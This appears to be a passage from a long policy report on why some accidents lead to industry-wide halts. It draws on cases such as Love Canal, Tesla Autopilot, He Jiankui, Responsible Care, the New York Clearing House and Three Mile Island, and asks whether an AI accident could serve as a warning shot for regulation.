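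Microbiologists objected that the definitions were too broad. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research. If careless laboratory work is the common cause, he has a point, because training could also prevent accidents with anthrax, which the ban mostly does not cover. But training cannot make an enhanced virus less dangerous if it escapes, and that may be reason enough not to do the worst experiments.

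The 2025 suspension did not end when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged would stay paused until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. NIH listed the guidance deadline as 120 days, or 17 November, though the policy mentions 120 days in one place and 180 in another. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the work as paused. As far as is publicly known, the work was still paused in early December 2026, 19 months after Trump's order.

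## Why a few accidents provoke a response and most do not

The US government paused some virus research in 2025 without a new accident, yet most accidents stop work only at the organisation that had them. Explaining the difference requires comparing accidents that stopped a field with accidents that didn't. Suppose nine out of ten accidents that stopped a field had a well-known victim. If nine out of ten of the others did too, having a well-known victim wouldn't explain why some accidents stopped a field.

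An accident can attract little national attention at the time and become famous later. In June 1969 oily waste on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland burned for 24 minutes and damaged two railway bridges. Americans now remember the fire as one of the events that started the environmental movement. But *Not All Events Are Attended Equally* (Hoffman and Ocasio, 2001) found no report of it from the time in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal or the trade magazine Chemical Week. The fire became famous later, when environmentalists and officials needed an example of how bad pollution had been.

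### Eight events and one industry

Hoffman and Ocasio studied why the American chemical industry paid attention to some environmental events and ignored others. They chose four events that historians consider important and paired each with a similar one. They measured the industry's attention by counting articles about each event in Chemical Week, and attention outside the industry by counting articles in two newspapers.

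| Pair | Chemical Week, first year | New York Times, first year | Wall Street Journal, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on pesticides, 1962 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book predicting economic collapse, 1972 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Love Canal, a neighbourhood built around a chemical dump, 1978 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Cuyahoga River fire, 1969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | 2 | 124 | 108 |
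| Burmah Agate oil spill, 1979 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | 3 | 31 | 5 |
| Earth Day's twentieth anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 33 | 2 |

The size of an accident did not explain the attention it got, since the two tankers each spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The industry's attention did not simply follow newspaper coverage either, which was far greater for the Exxon Valdez than for Love Canal. Novelty was also not enough, as the burning river was highly unusual but drew little attention.

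Whether outsiders blamed the industry mattered more. Cleveland's newspaper treated the river fire as an embarrassment to the city and named no company. At Love Canal, Hooker Chemical was the obvious culprit, and reporters soon asked how other companies had disposed of their waste. An event could also get the industry's attention without blame if it threatened the industry's image. Chemical Week covered the Exxon Valdez because people were asking whether the industry's chemicals could break up the oil.

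Only *Silent Spring* and Love Canal held the chemical industry's attention for the whole year. In both cases, outsiders and the industry kept arguing about who was responsible, and the accusation contradicted the industry's view of itself as a scientific enterprise that improved people's lives. The protesters of 1970 also blamed chemical companies, but the companies dismissed them as students who knew little science. Rachel Carson, who wrote *Silent Spring*, was harder to dismiss because she was a marine biologist.

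This study avoids the worst of the selection problem because it includes events that the industry ignored. But Hoffman and Ocasio drew their explanation from the same eight events that it fits, so it would have to be tested on others. They also measured attention in only one magazine, where ten articles a year counted as a lot. Their results may explain why an accident becomes an issue for a whole industry, but an issue can concern an industry for years without stopping work, and none of the eight events halted chemical production.

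### Three explanations

Political scientists call an accident that pushes a problem up the government's agenda a *focusing event*. John Kingdon, who popularised the idea, wrote that problems often "need a little push" before officials notice them. He said the push could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argued that this definition was too broad and that later writers had mostly narrowed it to sudden, unpredictable events.

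Thomas Birkland had already proposed a stricter definition in the 1990s, and *During Disaster* (2021), a paper he co-wrote, repeats it. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably regard it as harmful or as a sign of greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials cannot prepare a reassuring account before anyone asks for one.

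In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and argued that an event's effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Environmental groups had wanted a stricter oil spill law for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and Congress passed one the following year. No comparable lobby existed for hurricanes, despite the enormous damage they do. On this account, an accident should lead to hearings and bills if advocates already have a proposal, and otherwise attention should fade. Birkland was explaining how issues reach the agenda, and many that do never lead to a law.

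The psychologist Paul Slovic was interested in what people infer from an accident. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), he, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff criticised a common way of estimating an accident's impact on society. Analysts raised the number of deaths to a power α, usually greater than 1, so that one large accident counted for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. If α is 1.5, for example, one accident that kills 100 people counts as 1,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each count as 100 in total.

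Slovic and his colleagues concluded that the number of deaths alone can't predict an accident's impact on society, because people also treat accidents as signs of future trouble. He called this *signal value*. A train crash can kill many people and change little because trains are familiar, whereas a small accident with an unfamiliar technology may lead people to expect much worse. Slovic's usual example was Three Mile Island, which killed nobody but cost the nuclear industry a fortune. In 1987 he wrote that a small accident in a recombinant DNA laboratory could also have huge social consequences.

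Signal value resembles the calculation in the worked example of a shared flaw, but it concerns what the public believes rather than what the evidence supports. If people react to an accident because they see it as a sign of what is to come, their alarm should fade once investigators trace the accident to a local cause.

Some accidents may provoke a response because of an *availability cascade*, in which each person who repeats a fear makes it easier to bring to mind and so more convincing to the next person. This happens because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this tendency with two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the apparent beliefs of others, who may know just as little. In a reputational cascade, people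 say what those around them seem to think, because they would lose approval by disagreeing. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for those who try to start an availability cascade, including companies and officials as well as campaigners.

The main example is Love Canal. The chemical company Hooker had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there by 1953 and sold the land to the local school board for $1. After heavy rain in the 1970s, residents feared that the chemicals were resurfacing. Federal officials reported in 1978 that the water was safe to drink, but Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went door to door organising protests and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. The state moved 239 families that summer. Studies reporting high rates of miscarriage and damaged chromosomes then made national news, though reviewers later discredited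 them. In May 1980 residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered another 700 families to be relocated. That year Congress set aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites around the country.

According to Kuran and Sunstein, nobody has proved that Love Canal seriously endangered anyone. They may be too confident, since state researchers later reported more premature births than expected among women who had lived there. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their three main cases because they thought the public had overreacted, so their article can't show how often fear spreads or how often it is excessive. In a footnote, they admit to using striking examples to persuade their readers.

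In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticized Sunstein's wider work on risk and argued that people judge risks partly by their views of how society should work. They said that leaving decisions to experts who weigh costs against benefits would therefore hide a dispute about values, but conceded that hiding it might keep some divisive politics out of the law. If they are right, the same accident can alarm one part of the public but not another.

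These explanations often fit the same case, but they imply different responses to reassuring evidence. In 2003 the FDA eased its hold on gene therapy trials after its advisers separated the risky trials from the rest, as one would expect if officials were responding to a signal. After Jesse Gelsinger's death, volunteers stayed away even though inspectors found few other badly run trials. That looks more like a cascade, although the 652 missing safety reports also gave people a good reason to distrust reassurance.

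### Two accidents that did not stop a field

Joshua Brown died on 7 May 2016 when his Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a road in Florida. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's assisted driving system. Neither Brown nor the software braked for the white trailer against a bright sky. During 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

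This was the first death widely linked to such a system, though a driver in China may have died in a similar crash that January. It had most of the features in the three explanations: an unfamiliar technology, a well-known company and a named victim. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, had a proposal ready and urged Tesla to switch off automatic steering until the company had changed the system. Tesla refused, and other carmakers went on selling and developing similar features.

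The crash did not meet Birkland's condition that the public and officials learn of an event at about the same time. Tesla told the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, about the crash in May, but the public learned of it only on 30 June, when the agency opened an investigation. By the time people heard the news, officials were already looking into the crash, and anyone who was worried could wait for the result.

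The blame was also easy to divide. Tesla pointed out that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the lorry had failed to give way. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect. It added that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla introduced automatic steering, but a consultancy that later obtained the data found that most of the cars lacked the mileage records needed for the calculation. The NTSB did criticise Tesla for letting drivers stop paying attention for so long, but that was in September 2017, 16 months after the crash, when a halt was no longer under discussion.

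The second case caused much more outrage. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Their own children could inherit the changes. He had worked largely in secret. Within days, China ordered him to stop, and in December 2019 a Chinese court found that he had used forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

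In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making gene-edited babies. Governments would promise to allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research on embryos continued. Paul Berg signed the call, but David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 recombinant DNA letter with him, opposed fixed rules that might be hard to change. Baltimore had chaired the Hong Kong conference where He Jiankui presented his work. The conference's organisers had called He's experiment irresponsible, but they proposed working out standards for doing such work safely and ethically rather than ruling it out.

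No global moratorium followed He Jiankui's use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The World Health Organization advised regulators in July 2019 not to approve such work, and Russia's health ministry called it premature when a biologist in Moscow said he wanted to try. At least 70 countries already prohibited it, so a moratorium would have added little in most places. It would also have stopped hardly anyone, because He's team was the only one known to have started a pregnancy this way, whereas many laboratories could have done the experiments that biologists deferred in 1974.

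In May 2025, three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies renewed the call for a moratorium on heritable editing, this time for ten years. Their members treat patients without changing the DNA that patients pass on, and did not want the public to confuse this work with heritable editing. By the end of October, an American company, Preventive, had still announced about $30 million for research into editing embryos. It said it would not try to create a baby unless the research showed that this was safe. By the end of 2025, no government had turned the proposal into an international moratorium.

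### Comparing the cases

This comparison excludes recombinant DNA because no accident preceded its moratorium. Of the eight accidents below, the first four led to halts across many organisations, and the last four led to narrower halts or none.

| Accident and year of response | New kind of accident? | Famous victim? | Concealment? | Organisations a halt would cover | What it stopped or would have stopped |
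|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French leukaemias, 2003 | Yes | No | No | Those running 27 US trials | Enrolment of new patients |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | No | No | BP understated the leak | About 20 companies | New wells; producing wells carried on |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | No | Not by German companies | Four companies | Seven of Germany's 17 reactors |
| Baidu's taxis, 2026 | Yes | No | Baidu published no cause | Several companies | Expansion; other companies' taxis kept running |
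| Gelsinger's death, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sponsors of about 200 US applications | Treatment of volunteers |
| Brown's death, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Nearly eight weeks of public silence | Several carmakers | A feature that owners had paid for |
| Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | About 50 companies in California alone | Road tests |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Yes | Only under pseudonyms | Yes | One known team | Almost nothing |

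Novelty explains little of the difference. All four accidents in the lower half of the table were new, while offshore blowouts and reactor meltdowns had both happened before. Fame explains even less, since none of the four broad halts involved a famous victim. Eleven men died on Deepwater Horizon, but the news coverage was mostly about oil. Concealment made matters worse for gene therapy and later for Cruise, but it appears in both halves of the table, and the 2003 hold happened without it.

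An accident may be more likely to lead to a moratorium when few organisations are involved. Regulators can reach four reactor operators more easily than 50 car developers, and a small group can more easily agree to stop. But the creation of gene-edited babies involved the fewest people and led to no moratorium, because the group was so small that there was little reason for one.

The table omits trust in the regulator because nobody measured it consistently across these cases, and its effect could go either way. People who trust a regulator may let a sector carry on while it investigates, as they usually do after a plane crash. The Interior Department's inspectors had a poor reputation by the summer of 2010, so their finding that most other rigs were sound did little to reassure anyone. But a trusted regulator can also end a halt more easily, because people will believe it when it says the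 danger has passed.

Legal power is the best-supported condition for a broad halt. In all four broad halts, the government already controlled what every organisation in the sector could do. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can order a halt without the power to enforce it. However, the table could also have included voluntary halts, and none of the broad ones was voluntary. Legal power was not sufficient, because the FDA had it in 1999 and stopped only a few programmes.

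How much a halt would disrupt also seems to matter. Each of the broad halts spared most of what was already under way: producing oil wells, ten German reactors, licensed taxis and patients who had already been treated. It is much easier for a government to freeze new work when existing work can continue. In Tesla's case, a halt would have taken away something thousands of customers already had.

Eight cases are far too few to establish which conditions lead to a halt. If six conditions had nothing to do with halts, and each was present in four of the eight cases by chance, the probability that at least one would match the four halts exactly would be about 8%. Counting conditions that match exactly in reverse, as famous victims nearly do here, it would be about 16%. The risk of a false pattern is higher still, because whoever decides what counts as "new" or "concealed" already knows how each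 case ended. The table is therefore not good evidence that a famous victim protects an industry. The pattern for legal power is more believable, but only because there is an obvious reason for it.

### Will an AI accident be a warning shot?

People who worry about advanced AI often talk about a *warning shot*, an accident bad enough to frighten governments into acting but small enough to leave them time. They disagree about whether one would work.

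People who expect an AI accident to trigger a moratorium point out that most safety rules followed disasters. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 in front of a television audience that included many schoolchildren, no shuttle flew for 32 months while NASA changed both the design and its management. An accident also provides a real case, which is harder for a company to dismiss than a hypothetical one. By Birkland's reasoning, an AI accident should be well placed to prompt a response, because researchers, campaigners and some company employees already have proposals ready. But NASA grounded its own shuttles and had no competitor to worry about, so Challenger is weak evidence that an accident at one AI company would stop another.

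Others expect people to explain the accident away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made an argument of this kind in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that no event in AI will do the same. The mechanism is like Kuran and Sunstein's reputational cascade, except that people copy each other's calm instead of their fear.

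People could also blame an AI accident on other things, such as a careless company, a user who ignored the instructions, or a fault that the next version has already fixed. Tesla's critics heard all three explanations after Brown's death. The accident might also involve a different danger from the one that worries people most. A chatbot that gives a teenager terrible advice could lead to strict rules for chatbots and none for systems that might escape human control.

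Each side could cite Covid-19 as evidence. Suspicion of a laboratory leak added to the pressure for the American ban on funding the most dangerous experiments, but the ban came more than six years after the first cases.

Sceptics are probably right to doubt that an accident would lead to a moratorium where the government does not already have the power to stop every developer. In the United States, an accident without a clear common cause seems more likely to lead to hearings and a few voluntary pauses than to a moratorium. The breaches of July 2026 led at first to pauses by two companies. A moratorium is more plausible in China, where officials froze robotaxi expansion without passing a new law. It would also be more plausible in the United States if Congress created a licensing system before the accident.

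Some engineers think an accident is useful mainly because it shows in detail how a system failed, so that others can reproduce the fault and prevent it. Aviation became safe largely in this way, and they argue that a general pause would cut off the experience that safety research needs. This is a good argument about faults that cause limited damage and that outsiders can examine. It is weaker for AI if the first serious failure could be too large to recover from, or if the company involved decides how much of the evidence others see.

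## How one company's accident harms its competitors

An accident can harm a company's competitors even when no authority orders them to stop. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, volunteers also stayed away from trials at hospitals that had done nothing wrong. A *spillover* is the loss or gain that one organisation's accident brings to others in its sector. Many spillovers happen because companies have a *shared reputation*, meaning that the public and officials trust or distrust the sector as a whole. Any company can damage the trust that all of them depend on. Competitors therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety, and in a few industries they have set up bodies to look after it.

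### What kind of good is a reputation for safety?

Economists classify goods by whether a supplier can keep people from using them, and whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Street lighting is a *public good* because it shines on everybody, and one person's use doesn't dim it for others. A subscription television channel is a *club good* because the supplier can shut out anyone who hasn't paid, but a new viewer takes nothing from existing ones. A fishery in the open sea is a *common resource* because it is hard to keep boats out, and every fish one boat catches is gone for the others.

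An industry's reputation for safety works mostly like a public good. Every airline benefits from the belief that flying is safe, including an airline that does little to earn it, and passengers' trust in one airline doesn't reduce their trust in another. But careless companies can damage that reputation for everyone, much as overfishing can empty a fishery, so management scholars often call it a "reputation commons".

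An industry's shared reputation differs from a fishery in two ways. Fishing always depletes the stock, whereas an airline can rely on public trust every day without reducing it, and does damage only when something goes wrong. A fishery also recovers only if boats catch less. A reputation consists of perceptions, as Yue and Ingram point out in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, so an industry may be able to improve it without changing how it behaves.

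An industry can turn part of its reputation into a club good by certifying careful companies. This works only if outsiders pay attention to the certificate and careless companies can't get one.

### The argument for joint safety rules

An accident at one company costs its competitors money, but the company ignores that cost when it decides how much to spend on safety. Companies therefore spend less on safety than would be best for them as a group, and rules that apply to all of them could leave each better off.

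Suppose an industry has five companies. An accident costs the company responsible $100 million and each of the other four $25 million, or $200 million altogether. For $15 million, a company can install a safety measure that cuts its own chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 million to that company (10% of $100 million), so the company won't pay for it. But it is worth $20 million to the five companies together, more than the $15 million it costs.

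| Companies that install the measure | Net gain to each that installs it ($ million) | Net gain to each that does not ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| One | −5 | 2.5 |
| Two | −2.5 | 5 |
| Three | 0 | 7.5 |
| Four | 2.5 | 10 |
| Five | 5 | |

If all five install the measure, each ends up $5 million better off. But a company can save $5 million by leaving it out, whatever the others do, so companies would probably break a mere promise to install it. A fine of slightly more than $5 million would deter this if inspectors caught every violator, but if they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed $10 million.

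The result changes if customers respond to an accident by switching to the other companies. If each competitor gains $5 million instead of losing $25 million, an accident costs the group only $80 million. The measure is then worth $8 million to the group, less than it is worth to the company that installs it. A rule requiring all five companies to install it would leave each $7 million worse off.

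These figures leave out harm to the public. If each accident also did $100 million of uncompensated damage to neighbours, the measure would be worth another $10 million, or $18 million in total even with customers switching. Society would then want the measure although the industry did not. The argument can therefore explain when companies will want joint rules, but not when the public needs them.

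### Do the premises hold?

Good evidence shows that one company's accident or other failure often costs its competitors money. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study of drug recalls in which the shares of 50 competing companies fell by 1% after one company's recall. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that recalled them.

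But competitors sometimes gain. Yue and Ingram describe how, when American states began banning alcohol, a ban in one state led to more breweries in neighbouring states. When many neighbouring states had bans, however, the number of local breweries fell, because the bans threatened the legitimacy of brewing itself. Both results have also occurred in the self-driving car industry. California let Waymo expand a few months after it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, while China stopped Pony AI and WeRide from expanding after Baidu's taxis broke down. A competitor is probably more likely to gain if customers can easily switch and outsiders can tell the companies apart.

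Companies sometimes consider the harm an accident would do to the rest of the industry. One that owned three of the five plants in the example would value the measure at $15 million, because an accident at one of its plants would also hurt its other two. A well-known company may have a similar reason to protect the whole industry's reputation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) asked business students which chemical companies they had heard of, and found that the better-known ones were more likely to join the industry's safety programme.

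Lawsuits and regulation may already make companies spend the right amount on safety, in which case joint rules would only add cost. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If one of the five were worth only $40 million, an accident would cost it at most that much, and the measure would be worth no more than $4 million to it. A small company with little to lose may therefore be the greatest danger to its competitors.

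The last premise, that joint rules can leave everyone better off, is the most doubtful. It holds only if members obey the rules, inspection costs less than it saves, and larger members don't use the rules to shut out competitors. The American chemical industry tried joint rules in the 1980s, and economists have studied the results unusually closely.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a poisonous gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. "This is not a Carbide issue," said the company's chairman, Warren Anderson. "This is an industry issue." Others in the industry agreed, though Anderson had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. Insurers became reluctant to cover businesses that handled chemicals, even harmless ones. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the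 chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to King and Lenox, industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices on subjects such as emergency planning, pollution and talking to neighbours. The codes did not specify how much a company had to achieve. Each company assessed its own progress, and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

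Barnett and King studied how accidents at chemical plants and refineries affected share prices. They searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 and kept 92 accidents that killed or injured someone and did not coincide with other important company news. They left out Bhopal as too extreme. For 735 companies with chemical operations, they compared each share price five days after an accident with the price they would have expected from movements in the whole market.

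Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, an accident at one company cut its competitors' share prices by about 1.1% on average. Before Bhopal the loss had been about 0.3%, and once the programme began it was negligible. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period. In an industry with dozens of companies, the competitors' combined losses could therefore be much larger than those of the company at fault.

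The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. The drop after 1989 might also have had other causes. Barnett and King found no sign of the gradual decline that would be expected if investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, but federal rules on preventing chemical accidents became stricter in 1992.

A comparison between companies is more convincing. After Responsible Care began, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry. Once Barnett and King allowed for this, they found no significant general benefit from the programme. Members were also no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. On this evidence, Responsible Care provided a public good, because members paid for it and non-members benefited just as much.

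*Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007) did find a benefit only for members of Responsible Care. Chemical companies' share prices became more volatile, meaning they swung more sharply, after Bhopal. Volatility then decreased for members but not for non-members. Both findings can be true, since investors may have considered members steadier in general but still treated all companies alike in the days after an accident.

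None of this shows whether chemical plants became cleaner or safer. King and Lenox studied pollution at 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical a plant released by its toxicity, then compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of that size and line of business. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the tests they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over this period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused.

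King and Lenox were cautious about saying that membership had made things worse, because the slower improvement disappeared when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. They used data up to 2001 and a method meant to account for companies choosing whether to join. Some companies may have joined for protection from criticism and then made less effort.

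In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Their slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, refer to accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people.

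The true effect was probably smaller than 69.3%. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the pressure from pollution regulators that pushed some companies to join, and assumed that this pressure did not itself prevent accidents. But a manager who expects a pollution inspection may well repair faulty valves too, which could prevent accidents. When the two researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Even that reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

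From 2005 the association required outside certifiers to check members' compliance, as critics had long wanted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Independent checks may do little good if certifiers mainly check whether a company has the right procedures on paper.

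Responsible Care therefore seems to have reduced accidents somewhat, but either left pollution unchanged or made it worse. This makes sense if companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation. An explosion makes the news and hurts every company in the industry, but hardly anyone notices when a plant's routine emissions are too high.

### The New York Clearing House

Commercial banks in nineteenth-century Manhattan depended on one another even more than chemical companies do. Depositors could not tell which banks were sound, so when one failed they rushed to withdraw their money from others. The United States had no central bank to lend to a sound bank in this position, so the bank had to sell its assets quickly and cheaply to raise cash, and might fail as a result.

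In 1853, 52 banks founded the New York Clearing House Association to settle cheques between them. During a panic in 1857, it also began lending to members in trouble. It gave them certificates they could use instead of cash when settling with other members, which left their cash free for depositors. Borrowers paid interest, later between 6% and 10%, so a bank with spare cash could profit from helping, and a weak bank had a reason to borrow only what it needed. If a borrower failed, the other members shared the loss in proportion to their capital.

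Members therefore had good reason to watch each other, and the Clearing House gave them ways to do it. Every bank had to report its condition weekly and hold high reserves. The Clearing House could inspect a bank's books at any time, for example after a rumour, and could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Expulsion was a serious threat because only members could get emergency loans.

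Yue and Ingram report that membership in the Clearing House reduced a bank's failure rate by 56%, after accounting for differences between members and non-members. Non-members also benefited, because panics became milder. The failure rate among all Manhattan's commercial banks was lower than before the Clearing House existed, and no higher than under government regulation after 1914.

The power to exclude firms eventually ruined the New York Clearing House. *The Failure of Private Regulation* (Yue, Luo and Ingram, 2013) traces 240 Manhattan banks and trust companies. Trust companies had begun by managing wealthy people's money but came to compete with banks for deposits. The Clearing House kept them out and increased the capital it required of new members tenfold. Its members' share of the market fell from 90% in 1853 to less than 40% by 1907. On 22 October that year, during another panic,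 the city's third-largest trust company, the Knickerbocker, asked for an emergency loan. The Clearing House refused because the Knickerbocker was not a member, and the trust company failed. Ten banks and trust companies in the New York area failed within four days.

The Clearing House's members had misjudged how much they depended on companies outside it. Yue and colleagues found that when the share of banks and trust companies outside the Clearing House was 14 percentage points higher, the odds of a member failing were about 2.5 times as high. Exclusion grew over decades when much else about banking also changed, so it may not account for all of the added risk. Still, the Knickerbocker case shows how an association can hurt its own members by refusing to help a competitor. The Federal Reserve replaced the Clearing House as regulator in 1914.

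### Nuclear operators as hostages

A nuclear company could run its reactors perfectly and still lose them if another company's accident turned the public or the government against nuclear power. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its founding chairman said the companies had realised that an event at any plant in the country would affect every other plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," he said. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea.

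INPO sends teams to inspect and grade every plant, usually about every two years, and the teams include experienced staff from other operators. It discusses the results with the companies' chief executives as a group, and they dislike having their peers see a bad grade. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. In the worked example, the safety measure costs the company $5 million more than it is worth to the company, so an insurer could cover the difference by charging $5 million less if the company installed it.

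The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, backs up this peer pressure. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks being shut down as well as losing their respect. The chemical association had no such regulator to call on, and antitrust law limited how harshly its members could punish one another.

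INPO also had an easier job. There were far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation limited competition between the operators, so they could share what they had learned without helping a rival take their customers.

Rees thought INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than for the Clearing House. All American nuclear operators belong to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, which may explain some of any reduction in risk.

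### Protecting the reputation instead of the public

Joint rules might improve an industry's reputation without making it safer. Andrew King, who worked on two of the studies of Responsible Care, told his university's business school that such programmes might gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public (Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*). He was worried because the programme had reduced spillovers without attracting more responsible companies or, as far as he had found, improving its members' performance.

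A successful publicity campaign could even make an industry less safe. Suppose the five companies in the example paid for advertisements and plant tours that cut each competitor's loss from an accident from $25 million to $5 million. An accident would then cost the group $120 million instead of $200 million, and the $15 million safety measure would be worth only $12 million to them. They would no longer have a financial reason to require it, although accidents would be just as dangerous to the neighbours as before.

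Defenders of such programmes can reply that the public sometimes exaggerates a danger, and that telling people the facts is then useful in itself. After Bhopal, according to a Monsanto executive, even minor spills became front-page news. Barnett and King quote a city manager who lost his fears after touring a local Exxon plant, though he still thought it ludicrous to expect industry to be safe all the time. He sounds better informed rather than deceived. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right that Responsible Care prevented accidents, it was more than publicity.

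Share prices can't show whether a programme reduces accidents, because they would recover whether the public had learned the truth or merely been reassured, so the accidents themselves have to be counted. King says a programme needs credible penalties, open information, outsiders who understand that information and independent verification. The Clearing House managed with less independence, since its inspectors worked for the banks they inspected. They probably took the job seriously because the members would have to pay if a borrower failed. By contrast, a chemical company that overlooked a competitor's faults risked a fall of about 1% in its share price, and only if there was an accident.

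## What halts cost and what they achieve

Safety programmes exist to prevent accidents, so counting accidents is a fair way to judge them. Halts are harder to judge. A halt may prevent a second accident, give investigators time to find a fault, or preserve the public's trust. But it also delays the technology's benefits, and a long halt can drive away work and staff.

These gains and losses are effects of a halt only if they would not have happened without it. A declining industry loses staff even without a halt, and companies can sometimes fix a fault without stopping work. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt, so people who disagree about the losses it caused are often making different assumptions about that.

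Nuclear power offers the best evidence on the effects of halts. Several governments stopped reactors or new licences after accidents, sometimes for years, and there are good records of orders, electricity prices and deaths.

### The licensing pause after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. After the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, about half the core melted. Around 144,000 people left the area over five days. But the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. In its own history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

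After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences. In February 1980 it resumed letting new reactors load fuel and begin low-power tests, and that August it issued its first full-power licence since the accident. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island did not restart until 1985.

Congress rejected a broader halt. In July 1979 the Senate voted down a six-month moratorium on construction permits, according to the League of Conservation Voters (1979), an environmental group that scores politicians' votes. Six members of the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, wanted to stop construction permits until the various inquiries were complete. Four opposed this and two abstained. In *Supplemental Views*, one of the six regretted that they had fallen one vote short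 of the seven they needed. The House then rejected a six-month moratorium by 254 votes to 135, according to the League's *Nuclear Construction Moratorium*. But in December Carter said that the NRC would pause both licences and construction permits while it carried out reforms, and urged it to finish within six months.

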